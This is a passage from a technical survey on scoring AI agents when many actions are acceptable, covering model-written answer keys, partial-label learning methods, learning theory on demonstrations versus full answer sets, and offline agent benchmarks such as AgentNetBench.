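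*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo et al., 2026) adapted the method to Khmer, the language of Cambodia, with an average of 365 references for each of 50 questions. The score combines keyword rules with the short runs of characters that an answer shares with the references. Scoring with 40 references from a single family of models ranked 19 models almost exactly as the full set did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, even though those 40 contained only 64% to 76% of the three-unit runs in human answers.

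That stability doesn't show that the ranking is right. When a native speaker ranked some of the answers, the benchmark's ranking matched the speaker's on 97% of pairs that compared a leading model with a small one. For pairs among the four leading models, it matched on 60%, where guessing would match on 50%.

Model-written references can also make coverage unequal, because a model's answers resemble its own references. Including a model's own answers in the key raised its score by up to 0.04 and changed eight of the 19 ranks. Loem and colleagues therefore leave out each model's own references when they score it, but this doesn't remove the advantage a model gets from references written by related models.

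Models produce less variety than people, too. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared five open models with people on three creative tasks, including thinking of uses for a rope and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A human response counted as covered if a model had produced something similar enough. The models covered 35% to 47% of human responses on average, while an equal number of other people's responses covered about 89%. The models mostly missed unusual responses, and pooling several models brought diminishing gains. These models were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better, but a key written by models could easily reject the same unusual answers that a small human key does.

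Filtering can make this worse. *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) uses a model to repeatedly mark where a speaker might pause in a sentence, and keeps only the versions that appear in more than a tenth of its attempts. That may suit pauses, which have fewer possibilities. In Choshen and Abend's data, a similar cut-off would leave one or two corrections per sentence, with a coverage of 37%, and discard the rare corrections, most of which are valid.

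Checking whether each candidate is valid keeps more of the rare ones. Zhan and colleagues had four models write corrections for 38,692 sentences, then used a small trained classifier to remove invalid ones. This cut the average number of corrections per sentence from 11.5 to 3.9. In a test against human judgments, 85% of the changes that the classifier approved were valid. An answer key that included the other 15% would accept invalid changes.

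### Estimating what is missing

An evaluator can estimate coverage without knowing the whole acceptable set. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next person's answer will be new as the share of recorded answers that occur only once. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) applies a related idea to language models, using the frequencies of different kinds of answer to estimate the probability of unseen kinds.

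Each of the ten versions of the "nutshell" sentence occurs once, so the estimated probability of a new version is 100%. The sample is small, but ten versions clearly aren't enough for matching whole sentences. If 40 airline employees handled the passenger's request and only one made a first move that nobody else made, the estimated probability of a new first move would be 1/40, or 2.5%.

The estimate applies only to the people or models that supplied the answers, so a thousand answers from one model mainly show what that model tends to do. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same answer. If the evaluator treats every wording of "Which date do you mean?" as a separate action, the answer key will never be complete, but if they all count as one action, a few dozen recordings may be enough.

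## What does partial-label learning teach about labels that come as sets?

When people record several answers for each item, the answer key becomes a set of labels. Partial-label learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sets, but it assumes that exactly one label in each training example's candidate set is true and that the training data doesn't show which one.

Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, give the example of a news photo with several faces and a caption that names the people without matching names to faces, so each face has several possible names, only one of which is correct. They also used scripts of the TV series *Lost*, which show who is in a scene but not which face is whose. From these sets of possible names, their system learned to name eight characters with an error rate of 6%. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous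 Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) applies similar methods to heart recordings with several possible diagnoses.

In agent grading, every action in the acceptable set is right. Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, call this disjunctive supervision and point out that its training data can look exactly like partial-label learning data. The difference is in how to score the result.

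Suppose an airline has this list for the passenger who wants an earlier flight: look up the reservation, look up the customer, ask about the date. It could be a list of acceptable actions. Or the airline's log could be damaged, so that the airline knows only that an employee did one of the three and wants to work out which. If the employee in fact looked up the reservation, the scores are:

| What the agent does | Score if all three are right | Score if one is the hidden truth |
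|---|---|---|
| Always looks up the reservation | 100% | 100% |
| Always looks up the customer | 100% | 0% |
| Picks one of the three at random | 100% | 33% |
| Always cancels the booking | 0% | 0% |

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a case that neither reading covers, in which several labels are correct but the learner sees only one.

### Training on a candidate set

Suppose a model gives the reservation look-up a probability of 0.5, the customer look-up 0.2, the question about the date 0.1, and mistakes 0.2 in total. Training changes the model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output fits the label badly. The usual loss for a single label is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. For the three candidates, this loss is 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30.

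The simplest method averages the three losses, which gives 1.54. Another uses only the lowest loss, which is 0.69 and belongs to the candidate the model already gives the highest probability.

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, proposed a compromise called PRODEN. It starts with equal weights on the candidates, then repeatedly resets each weight to the model's own probability for that candidate, divided by the total for the set S:

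w(j) = p(j) / the sum of p(k) over all k in S

Here the weights become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the weighted loss is 1.12.

The losses themselves matter less than the direction in which they move the model. The model computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. With cross-entropy, a training step changes each action's score in proportion to its weight minus its current probability:

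| Method | Reservation | Customer | Date | Mistakes, in total | Where training on this example alone leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −0.17 | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.20 | One third on each candidate |
| Most probable candidate only | +0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 | Everything on the reservation |
| PRODEN | +0.125 | +0.05 | +0.025 | −0.20 | Gradually, everything on the reservation |

Averaging spreads probability over the set, even if that lowers the probability of the most probable candidate. Using only the most probable candidate commits to it immediately. PRODEN raises all three scores at first, but it raises the most probable candidate's score most, so that candidate's lead keeps growing. In real training, other examples also change the model and can change which candidate ends up most probable.

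When only one label in a set is correct, the goal is to identify it, but committing to a label too early is risky. Lv and colleagues note that if a model starts by favouring a wrong label, it can keep doing so until training ends. They tested their method, PRODEN, on image datasets with ten classes, adding each wrong label to the candidate set with a probability of 0.7, so that a typical set contained about seven labels. On the two easier datasets, PRODEN still came close to a model trained on the true labels. Versions that kept the label weights equal, or put all the weight on the highest-scoring label at every step, did worse.

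Averaging the loss over the candidate labels doesn't have to spread probability across them, though. In *On the Robustness of Average Losses for Partial-Label Learning*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021) trace the spreading to cross-entropy, which grows without limit as a label's probability approaches zero, so giving any candidate almost no probability makes the average very large. Some other losses have an upper limit, such as the mean absolute error, which is 2(1 − p) for a single label with probability p. Its average over three candidates is 2 − (2/3)P, where P is their total probability, so it doesn't depend on how the model divides P among them.

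### When every label in the set is right

An agent's true score in a state, as defined at the start, is π(A∗(s) | s), the total probability of the acceptable actions. The natural loss is therefore:

−log π(A∗(s) | s)

In the example this is −log 0.8, or 0.22. The loss falls to zero once all the probability is on acceptable actions, however the agent divides it among them. *Loss-sensitive Training of Probabilistic Conditional Random Fields* (2011) also distinguishes objectives that require only the right total from those that also require an equal split. Averaged cross-entropy is clearly wrong here. An agent that always looks up the reservation never makes a mistake, but its averaged loss is infinite because it gives the other two acceptable actions zero probability.

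The total-probability loss also ends up favouring one action, because its training step is the same as PRODEN's when PRODEN's weights are up to date. Zombori and colleagues proved for a simple one-layer network that whenever one acceptable output is more probable than another, each step increases the ratio of its probability to the other's. In their demonstration, they trained a network with 100 possible outputs on one example with three acceptable outputs, and the acceptable output that happened to start with the highest probability ended up with nearly all the probability.

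Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reproduced the effect in a deeper network. The network was given two handwritten digits that stood for a red and a green light, and its only training signal was whether the pair obeyed the rule that at most one light is on. Three of the four combinations obey it. Over 20 runs, the network gave a large share of the probability to one of the three valid outputs, whichever valid pair it was given.

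None of this lowers the score, because the winning action is acceptable. But an agent that has settled on the reservation look-up by accident may keep trying it with passengers who have no booking code. Zombori and colleagues designed Libra-loss, a loss that keeps the ratios between acceptable outputs fixed unless other examples change them. In the flight example, it would move the probabilities from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 towards 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. In their experiments, it was also more robust than the alternatives when candidate sets were large or when a wrong label often accompanied the true one.

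Picking one answer from the set is useful when an answer has several parts that must fit together. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) studied puzzles such as Sudoku, where any valid solution is acceptable. A leading neural solver trained on single-solution puzzles solved 96% of puzzles of that kind but fewer than 25% of those with several solutions.

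Adding up the losses for all the solutions doesn't help, because a network can learn to mix parts of different solutions. For example, a puzzle might have two cells and two solutions, (0, 1) and (1, 0). A network that fills in each cell separately minimises the summed loss by giving 0 and 1 equal probability in both cells. If it then chooses each value at random, half its answers are (0, 0) or (1, 1), which are wrong. An airline agent that learned from two correct bookings could likewise request the flight from one and the seat from the other.

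One remedy is to train only on the solution closest to the network's current output. Nandwani and colleagues did better with a second network that learned which solution to train on. Their method gained up to 21 percentage points over methods that ignore the existence of multiple correct solutions.

The set of candidates is hard to list when sequences are long. Lu and Chow (2022) point out in *Weak Disambiguation for Partial Structured Output Learning* that s candidates at each of L positions make s^L possible sequences. Three acceptable actions at each of ten steps would make 59,049 trajectories. To label the words of a sentence, they cut it into short pieces and gave each candidate a confidence weight. Using short pieces is riskier for agents because, as with pooled references, pieces that are good on their own can combine into a bad plan.

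### When the true label can be found

A learner can find the true label even when nobody states it, by using the overlap between different sets. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) gives the example of people describing a picture of a caracal, a wild cat with tufted ears. The description "feline" also fits lions and other cats, and "tufted ears" also fits some owls. Together, the descriptions rule out lions and owls, leaving the caracal and a few relatives.

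When employees list acceptable actions, an evaluator should accept any action on any of their lists, provided that each employee listed only acceptable actions. Keeping only the overlap can exclude right actions. If one employee lists the two look-ups and another lists the customer look-up and the question about the date, only the customer look-up is on both lists, but all three actions are right.

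Narrowing down candidates works only if the wrong labels vary from example to example. Cour and colleagues measure this with the ambiguity degree, ε. Given an example and its true label, each wrong label has some probability of also being in the candidate set. The ambiguity degree is the highest such probability over all examples, true labels and wrong labels.

Let E be the share of predictions that fall outside their candidate sets, which anyone can observe. A prediction outside the set is certainly wrong, so the true error rate is at least E. When a prediction is wrong, it is inside the set with a probability of at most ε, so at least a share 1 − ε of the errors are visible. It follows that:

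E ≤ true error rate ≤ E / (1 − ε)

If 5% of predictions fall outside their sets and ε is 0.5, the true error rate is between 5% and 10%. If ε is 0.9, it could be as high as 50%.

If ε is 1, the upper bound is infinite. Cour and colleagues describe a failure case with three labels, where every set contains label 1 and one of the other two. The data would look the same whether label 1 was always correct or never correct, so more examples wouldn't help.

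The equivalent in an answer key is a bad action that always appears beside a good one. Suppose someone writing a template for flight changes always lists "cancel the booking" next to "look up the reservation", reasoning that the old flight must be cancelled eventually. An agent that cancels immediately would get full marks on every test item made from that template, and adding more items wouldn't expose the error. If only half the keys listed the cancellation, the agent would fail on the other half.

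The bound also applies to answer keys, with ε as the highest probability that a particular unacceptable action is in the key, but only if the keys contain every acceptable action. If they leave some out, false rejections can raise the measured error above the true error.

A few faulty keys have a limited effect. Cour and colleagues show that if high ambiguity is confined to a share δ of cases, ε can be calculated from the remaining cases and the upper bound rises by only δ. Faulty keys on 2% of test items would add at most two percentage points to the bound.

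Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, proved that an ambiguity degree below 1 is enough for learning to succeed, given enough data and a model capable of getting every example right. They also showed that this condition is stricter than necessary, because a wrong label that always accompanies the true one does no harm if no model the learner could choose would confuse the two. Learning can't be guaranteed if some available model makes mistakes but always predicts a label in the set. Similarly, a cancellation in the key is harmless as long as no agent cancels too early, but training an agent on that key could teach it to do so.

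### Comparing methods without true labels

Developers normally use validation data, examples set aside from training, to choose a model's settings and decide which saved version to keep. Most work on partial-label learning uses validation examples with true labels, even though the problem is supposed to provide none. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that many methods gained more from adding those examples to the training data than from using them for validation. It also found that two papers ranked the same methods differently on the same two datasets, despite using the same implementations and network designs.

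They compared 27 methods on 11 datasets, choosing settings by different validation scores and then measuring accuracy on test data with true labels. Two of the scores need only candidate sets:

- The covering rate is the share of examples where the model's top label is in the candidate set.
- The approximated accuracy gives partial credit when the top label is in the set. The credit is that label's probability divided by the total probability of the set. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.625.

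The covering rate overstates accuracy, because it also counts a wrong label as correct if it happens to be in the set. Wang and colleagues show that it exceeds true accuracy by at most the model's error rate times the ambiguity degree. A model with 80% accuracy can therefore have a covering rate of up to 90% when the ambiguity degree is 0.5.

They also prove that, on average, the covering rate ranks models correctly if every wrong label is equally likely to enter a set. Without that condition, the ranking can reverse. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and its wrong answers are in the set 10% of the time, while another is right 70% of the time and its wrong answers are in the set 90% of the time. Their covering rates are 82% and 97%, so the less accurate model ranks higher.

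Wang and colleagues studied label sets made by people by paying crowdworkers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and trucks. Ten workers saw each image and could choose several labels. They made 502,190 sets with 712,109 labels in total, or about 1.4 per set. One version of the dataset combines all ten workers' labels for each image, and the other keeps only the largest set, which often lacks the true label. Some wrong labels were much more common than others.

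The table shows test accuracy for three methods using the same type of network. ABS-GCE averages a loss with an upper limit, and DIRK is newer and more elaborate. The last column is the most favourable because true labels were used to choose both the settings and the best saved version of each network.

| Method and sets | Chosen by covering rate | Chosen by approximated accuracy | Chosen by true labels |
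|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN, all workers combined | 86.0% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| DIRK, all workers combined | 85.9% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| ABS-GCE, all workers combined | 74.2% | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| PRODEN, largest single set | 75.0% | 68.5% | 76.9% |
| DIRK, largest single set | 80.3% | 75.0% | 81.1% |
| ABS-GCE, largest single set | 75.2% | 72.9% | 76.0% |

The covering rate worked well even though the wrong labels weren't equally likely. With the largest single sets, using it instead of true labels lowered the typical method's result by about 1.5 points, and it beat approximated accuracy for 24 of the 26 methods in that test. Approximated accuracy relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model can raise its score by being more confident in whichever candidate it picked. In one case, approximated accuracy selected a model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the covering rate selected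 one with 61%.

No method was best everywhere, and PRODEN, from 2020, matched or beat many later, more complicated ones. Small details seem to matter a lot. CC, which uses the total-probability loss, has nearly the same training steps as PRODEN but reached only 80.7% on the combined sets.

Seventeen of the 26 methods were less accurate with the largest single sets than with the combined ones. So leaving out the true label probably did more harm than including extra wrong ones, although the two versions differ in other ways too. ABS-GCE was no less accurate with the single sets, which fits the theory that loss functions with an upper limit cope better with missing true labels.

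The covering rate is a better score for agents than for partial-label learning because, when the key is complete and correct, it equals the agent's accuracy and needs no correction for ambiguity.

### Removing unlikely candidates

Another approach shrinks the candidate sets during training. *Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning* (Fuchs and Kalinke, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Conformal prediction normally uses examples with known labels to find a cut-off, then keeps every label whose predicted probability is above it.

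In partial-label learning, the true labels are unknown, so their procedure trains a classifier on the candidate sets and uses its predictions as stand-in labels for a separate group of examples. It uses that group to set the cut-off, correcting for the classifier's likely mistakes, then removes candidates below the cut-off and trains again. They prove that the guarantee still holds for the true label, with an adjusted cut-off and error level, if the classifier learns well enough. They also report significant accuracy gains for several existing methods, including one that already removed candidates by a rule of thumb.

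This shouldn't be used to clean a list of acceptable actions. A cut-off of 0.15 would remove the question about the date from the flight example, because its probability is only 0.1. In partial-label learning, that label would probably be wrong, since only one of the three can be right, but for an agent it is an acceptable action that the model rarely takes. The guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only one true label per example.

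### Checking an answer key for bad actions

The ambiguity condition suggests an easy check on answer keys. Liu and Dietterich consider data where labels belong to groups of examples, as when a caption covers every face in a photo. Learning can succeed if no two labels always occur together, and they note that enough data can show whether this holds. An evaluator could similarly count how often each pair of actions appears together in the answer keys.

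Two labels that always share a candidate set are a warning sign in partial-label learning, because at most one of them can be true for each example. In an answer key, however, the two look-ups should usually appear together. A cancellation that appears beside the reservation look-up just as often would produce the same count, so someone who knows the airline's rules has to decide whether the cancellation belongs there. The counts at least show which pairs to check first.

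## How much does one demonstration reveal about the whole acceptable set?

A single recorded action usually leaves out other acceptable actions, whereas the candidate sets in partial-label learning contain too many labels. Recent theoretical work examines what a learner can do with such recordings and how much more it could do with other kinds of information.

### Three kinds of feedback

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* compares three kinds of feedback that a learner might get on each training example. Each has a counterpart in evaluation:

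| Feedback | In the flight example | Counterpart in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The full acceptable set | Both look-ups and the question about the date are right, and everything else is wrong | A complete and correct answer key |
| A yes or no on one proposed answer | "Is looking up the customer acceptable?" Yes | A checker or judge that is always right |
| One correct answer (a demonstration) | Looking up the reservation is right | A reference |

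With six actions, at least one of them acceptable, there are 63 possible acceptable sets. Seeing the full set leaves only one possibility. A demonstration of the reservation look-up leaves 32, because each of the other five actions may or may not be acceptable. If the learner instead asks whether the reservation look-up is acceptable, the answer yes also leaves 32, and no leaves 31.

By this count, a demonstration gives the learner about as much information as a yes-or-no answer. But a learner that chooses its own questions could find the whole set by asking whether each of the six actions is acceptable. With demonstrations, the choice belongs to the demonstrator, and a thousand demonstrations of the reservation look-up would still leave 32 possible sets.

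### When demonstrations are not enough

In this theory, a rule gives the acceptable set for every situation. The learner is given a class of possible rules, one of which is true. After seeing some examples, it picks one action in each new situation. A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if, for any error rate ε above zero, some finite number of examples gets the learner's error down to ε with high probability, whichever rule is true. When the examples are demonstrations, this must also hold however the demonstrator chooses among the acceptable actions.

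*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* proves that when there are finitely many possible labels and at most ℓ are correct in any situation, exactly the same classes can be learned from full sets of correct labels as from yes-or-no answers about single labels. Yes-or-no answers may take more examples, and in the paper's bounds the extra factor is the number of possible labels, because a question about a random label rarely concerns the one that matters. The result is less reassuring for an agent that writes its own messages, since such an agent has no short list of possible actions.

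Demonstrations can fail completely, even for a class that is very easy to learn from the other two kinds of feedback. The paper's counterexample has three labels, which could be asking about the date, looking up the reservation and looking up the customer. The airline has one of two kinds of policy:

- Under a lenient policy, asking is always acceptable. One of the look-ups is acceptable too, but which one varies from passenger to passenger without any pattern.
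- Under the strict policy, asking is never acceptable and both look-ups always are.

One full acceptable set, or one answer to "Is asking acceptable?", shows whether the airline's policy is lenient or strict. The learner can then avoid all mistakes by always asking under a lenient policy or always looking up the reservation under the strict one.

Now suppose the learner only has recordings of an employee who never asks. If the policy is lenient, the employee does whichever look-up it allows for that passenger. The same recordings would be correct under the strict policy, so they don't show which kind of policy is in force. If the strict policy has a probability of 1/3, asking a new passenger about the date is wrong with probability 1/3. Looking up the reservation is wrong if the policy is lenient and the only look-up it allows is the customer one, which has a probability of 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3.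 The same calculation applies to looking up the customer, so every action has a 1/3 chance of being wrong with a new passenger, however many recordings the learner has.

When a learner can't tell several rules apart, it needs an action that all of them accept. Here, the only action that both a lenient policy and the strict policy accept is the one look-up that nobody can predict. The paper proves that, in general, demonstrations are enough exactly when a learner given full sets could learn the answers shared by any group of up to ℓ + 1 rules. Larger groups add no further condition, because any group with no shared answer contains at most ℓ + 1 rules that already share none. These are any one rule in the group, which accepts at most ℓ answers, and, for each of those answers, a rule that rejects it.

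The counterexample relies on an employee who never asks passengers about the date. If employees asked just 1% of passengers, 300 recordings would have a 95% chance of including at least one such question, which would rule out the strict policy. But employees who all had the same training might well never ask.

### The cost when demonstrations are enough

Even when a class is learnable from demonstrations, learning it can take far more demonstrations than full acceptable sets. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class, a learner needs roughly 1/ε full sets to reach an error rate of ε, but may need 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations. With ε = 0.01 and ℓ = 3, that is roughly 100 full sets compared with 1,000,000 demonstrations.

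The proof arranges situations in a grid. With ℓ = 2, there could be two actions, A and B, and 10,000 situations in 100 rows and 100 columns. A coin toss in each cell decides which action is safe. The safe action is always acceptable, and the demonstrator always shows it. The other action is also acceptable, unless it is A and the cell is in one hidden row, or it is B and the cell is in one hidden column.

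In a cell it hasn't seen, the learner picks the unsafe action half the time. That action is wrong with probability 1/100, so the error rate there is 0.5%. The demonstrations contain no information about the hidden row and column, so the learner can improve only by seeing more cells. To halve the average error, it has to see half the grid, which takes about 6,900 demonstrations because some cells repeat.

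Full sets are much more useful here because a cell where only B is acceptable must be in the hidden row, and a cell where only A is acceptable must be in the hidden column. Each kind of cell turns up about once in 200 examples, so finding both takes about 300 examples on average. The learner can then choose B in that row and A in that column, and can go wrong only in the cell where they cross.

This is the worst case. The paper notes that some classes of similar complexity need only about 1/ε demonstrations.

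### When no rule fits exactly

So far, the true rule has been in the class that the learner considers. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) also studies what happens when it isn't. In each round, the learner chooses an answer and then gets feedback. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes, minus the number of rounds in which the best rule in the class has the wrong acceptable set.

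When a learner sees only demonstrations, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even when the class has only three rules. In that case, its average regret per round doesn't approach zero. If the learner is also told whether its own answer was right, regret grows no faster than about √(T log T), so the average shrinks towards zero. If it sees the full acceptable sets, regret for the same three rules stays below a constant.

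Suppose all passengers look the same to the learner, and the recordings show each of the three acceptable actions a third of the time. Perhaps both look-ups are acceptable for two thirds of passengers and only asking is acceptable for the rest. Asking is then wrong two thirds of the time, and either look-up is wrong a third of the time. But the recordings would look the same if asking and one look-up were acceptable for two thirds of passengers and only the other look-up were acceptable for the rest, so the learner can't tell which action to avoid. A learner that picks at random is wrong 4/9 of the time on average, compared with 1/3 for the best choice, a gap of 1/9. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* proves, for a class of this kind, that no learner can guarantee a smaller gap.

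### Why maximising likelihood can fail

Developers usually train on demonstrations by maximising likelihood, which means adjusting the model to give the recorded answers the highest possible probability. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even if every demonstration is correct and there are only two possible rules.

Suppose one rule accepts only looking up the reservation, the other also accepts looking up the customer, and the first is true. Every recording shows a reservation look-up, which fits both rules. In situations the recordings cover, the model with the highest likelihood copies them. In new situations, any behaviour that fits either rule gives the recordings the same likelihood, so the model may look up the customer every time and always be wrong. A real model would probably keep looking up the reservation,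 but maximising likelihood doesn't require it to.

Maximising likelihood can pick the wrong rule even if the model has to spread its probability evenly over every answer its chosen rule accepts. Suppose the true rule accepts eleven answers, a false rule accepts ten, and they share only one, which the demonstrator always shows. The true rule gives that answer a probability of 1/11 and the false rule gives it 1/10. Maximising likelihood therefore picks the false rule however many demonstrations there are, and the model is right only 10% of the time.

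Maximising likelihood works if the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small known class. Joshi and colleagues object that this requires a model of how particular people choose their answers, when the learner only needs a model of what makes an answer correct. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, a learner is always right without any data. It still can't learn to copy a demonstrator's choices on questions it hasn't seen, however much data it gets, so step matching would give it a poor score.

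### Learning without knowing about mistakes

Their alternative assumes that the true rule is on a known, finite list, and nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner picks the answer with the largest total weight of rules accepting it. Then it sees a demonstration and updates the weights:

- A rule that rejects the demonstration drops to zero.
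- A rule that accepts both the demonstration and the learner's answer keeps its weight.
- A rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer doubles.

With four possible rules for the flight example, the reservation look-up starts with a total weight of 2, the customer look-up with 3 and the question with 1. The learner therefore looks up the customer, and the demonstration shows the reservation look-up:

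| What the rule accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation look-up only | 1 | 2 |
| Either look-up | 1 | 1 |
| Customer look-up or question | 1 | 0 |
| Customer look-up only | 1 | 0 |

The next time, the reservation look-up has a weight of 3 and the customer look-up has a weight of 1, so the learner switches, although it never gets feedback on whether its first choice was a mistake.

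The total weight can't rise, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so at least as much weight is lost as gained. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total, the number of rules. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, while a simple majority vote among the rules that fit the demonstrations can make hundreds.

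To come within ε of the demonstrator's success rate, a learner needs a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. This logarithm is multiplied by 1/ε if the demonstrator is always right, and by as much as 1/ε² if the demonstrator sometimes errs.

This is consistent with the example of the lenient and strict policies because the class of rules in that example is enormous. With 100 passengers it has 2^100 + 1 rules, so the guarantee allows 100 mistakes, one for each passenger. A learner could do as well by memorising what the employee did for each passenger.

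The method isn't practical yet. Joshi and colleagues note that a straightforward version has to store and update every rule separately. If a neural network defines the rules, their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

### The benefit of several answers

Under pass@k, a system gives k answers and succeeds if any of them is right. When demonstrations are always correct, Joshi and colleagues use this setting to lower the limit on mistakes from log₂ of the number of rules to log base (k + 1) of that number. For 1,000 rules and three answers, the limit falls from nine mistakes to four.

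The benefit is larger when the demonstrator is imperfect. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that allowing just two answers reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

They explain this with an example that has two possible answers, only one of which is right. If the demonstrator picks the right answer 52% of the time, a learner that can give only one answer has to work out which one the demonstrator picks slightly more often. Counting 2,500 demonstrations would identify the right answer about 98% of the time. A learner that can give two answers gives both and needs no demonstrations.

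Allowing k answers, where k is more than two, also divides by log k the part of the requirement that depends on the number of rules. This gain can disappear if the learner must do well under every rule on the list at once, instead of under one fixed but unknown rule.

Giving several answers helps only if a person or a tool, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the good one. Chakraborty and Ma don't analyse a selector that makes mistakes. Giving several answers also suits proposals better than actions. An airline agent can safely do both look-ups, but it can't book two different flights and count only the better booking.

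### From learning to scoring

These theorems concern learning a predictor, an agent that acts acceptably in new situations, rather than estimating the score of an existing agent. An evaluator has an easier job in one respect, because it only has to decide whether the agent's action was good, without finding a good action itself. So the failure of demonstrations in learning doesn't prove that scores based on references are useless.

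As with step matching, a reference can show that an action is acceptable but not that it's unacceptable. If an agent matches correct references on 40% of test items, its true score on those items could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Recording more answers per item can raise the lower limit but never lowers the upper one. To show that an action is unacceptable, the evaluator needs other knowledge, for example that the task has only one right answer.

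A trustworthy yes-or-no answer can establish that an action is acceptable or that it isn't. If the evaluator asks about the action the agent took on each test item, the share of yes answers is the agent's score. With 600 test items and a true error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. This figure doesn't account for the mistakes that real checkers and judges make.

The evaluator can even collect the answers before knowing which agents it will test. A lemma in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* covers an evaluator that asks whether one random action per item is acceptable. With six actions and 600 items, the random action matches a given agent's choice about 100 times. If 10 of those answers are no, the estimated error rate is 6 · 10/600, or 10%. The standard error rises to about 3.1 points, but the same 600 answers can score any number of agents, as long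 as nobody used them to build the agents.

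## Can acceptable actions be recognised without a model judge?

An evaluator could score any agent accurately if it could always determine whether an action was acceptable. Benchmark builders have tried to approximate this with fixed rules, which take little compute and produce the same result every time. Some of these rules need only a few extra entries in an answer key, while others need a working copy of the software the agent operates.

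### Listing several actions for each step

In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made an offline test, AgentNetBench, from recordings of 100 tasks on Windows and Mac computers. They removed redundant steps by hand and added other valid actions at each remaining step. A click is correct if it lands inside the box around an accepted target. The test compares typed text with the reference by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. Keyboard shortcuts must match exactly, and the agent must end the task at precisely the right step.

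An agent can reopen a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut or through the history menu, and an answer key can list both. But the next screenshot still comes from the recording, so an agent can earn credit for opening the history menu but never get to use it. It also gets no credit for valid actions that the annotators didn't think of.

Many of the benchmark's steps may still have only one accepted action. Its statistics give 2,143 actions and two inconsistent counts of steps, 1,271 and 1,763. If the 2,143 actions include the alternatives, the average is between 1.2 and 1.7 accepted actions per step.

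The scores nevertheless track online success fairly well. The online results here come from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps per task:

| Model | Steps right on AgentNetBench | Tasks completed online |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
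| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the relation as a power law. Small differences offline become large ones online, which is expected when a task needs many correct actions in a row. OpenCUA-32B's step accuracy is 1.22 times that of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and over ten independent steps that advantage would multiply the success rate by about seven. OpenCUA-32B actually completed ten times as many tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

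OpenCUA-7B and OpenAI's agent are the only pair in the table whose order reverses. OpenCUA-7B, which trained on recordings from the same collection as the test, led by two points offline and trailed by two online, so listing alternative actions doesn't remove the advantage of having learned the demonstrators' habits. The comparison also can't show how much the alternatives helped, because it doesn't include a version of the test that accepts only one action per step.

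Agents that call software tools need a slightly different kind of key. Each call has a name and arguments, such as a date and a flight number, and the key can list the allowed values of each argument. A key that lists both "2026-05-03" and "3 May 2026" accepts the date in either format but rejects 4 May, which a measure of word overlap might accept.

Listing the acceptable values for each argument separately fails when the arguments depend on each other. Suppose a passenger would take the seven o'clock flight on 3 May or the nine o'clock flight on 4 May. A key that lists both dates and both times also accepts nine o'clock on 3 May, when the passenger may have a meeting. Listing complete calls avoids this. When a state in Li and colleagues' benchmark has too many possible calls to show a model at once, they ask the model for the tool and each argument separately, but they score the complete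 call.

### Computing the acceptable actions

If a program can predict what every action will do, it can identify the acceptable ones without a hand-written list. Li and colleagues did this in three simulators: ALFWorld (household tasks), BabyAI (a grid of rooms) and TextWorld (cooking games). Their program accepts any action that begins a shortest plan for the task.

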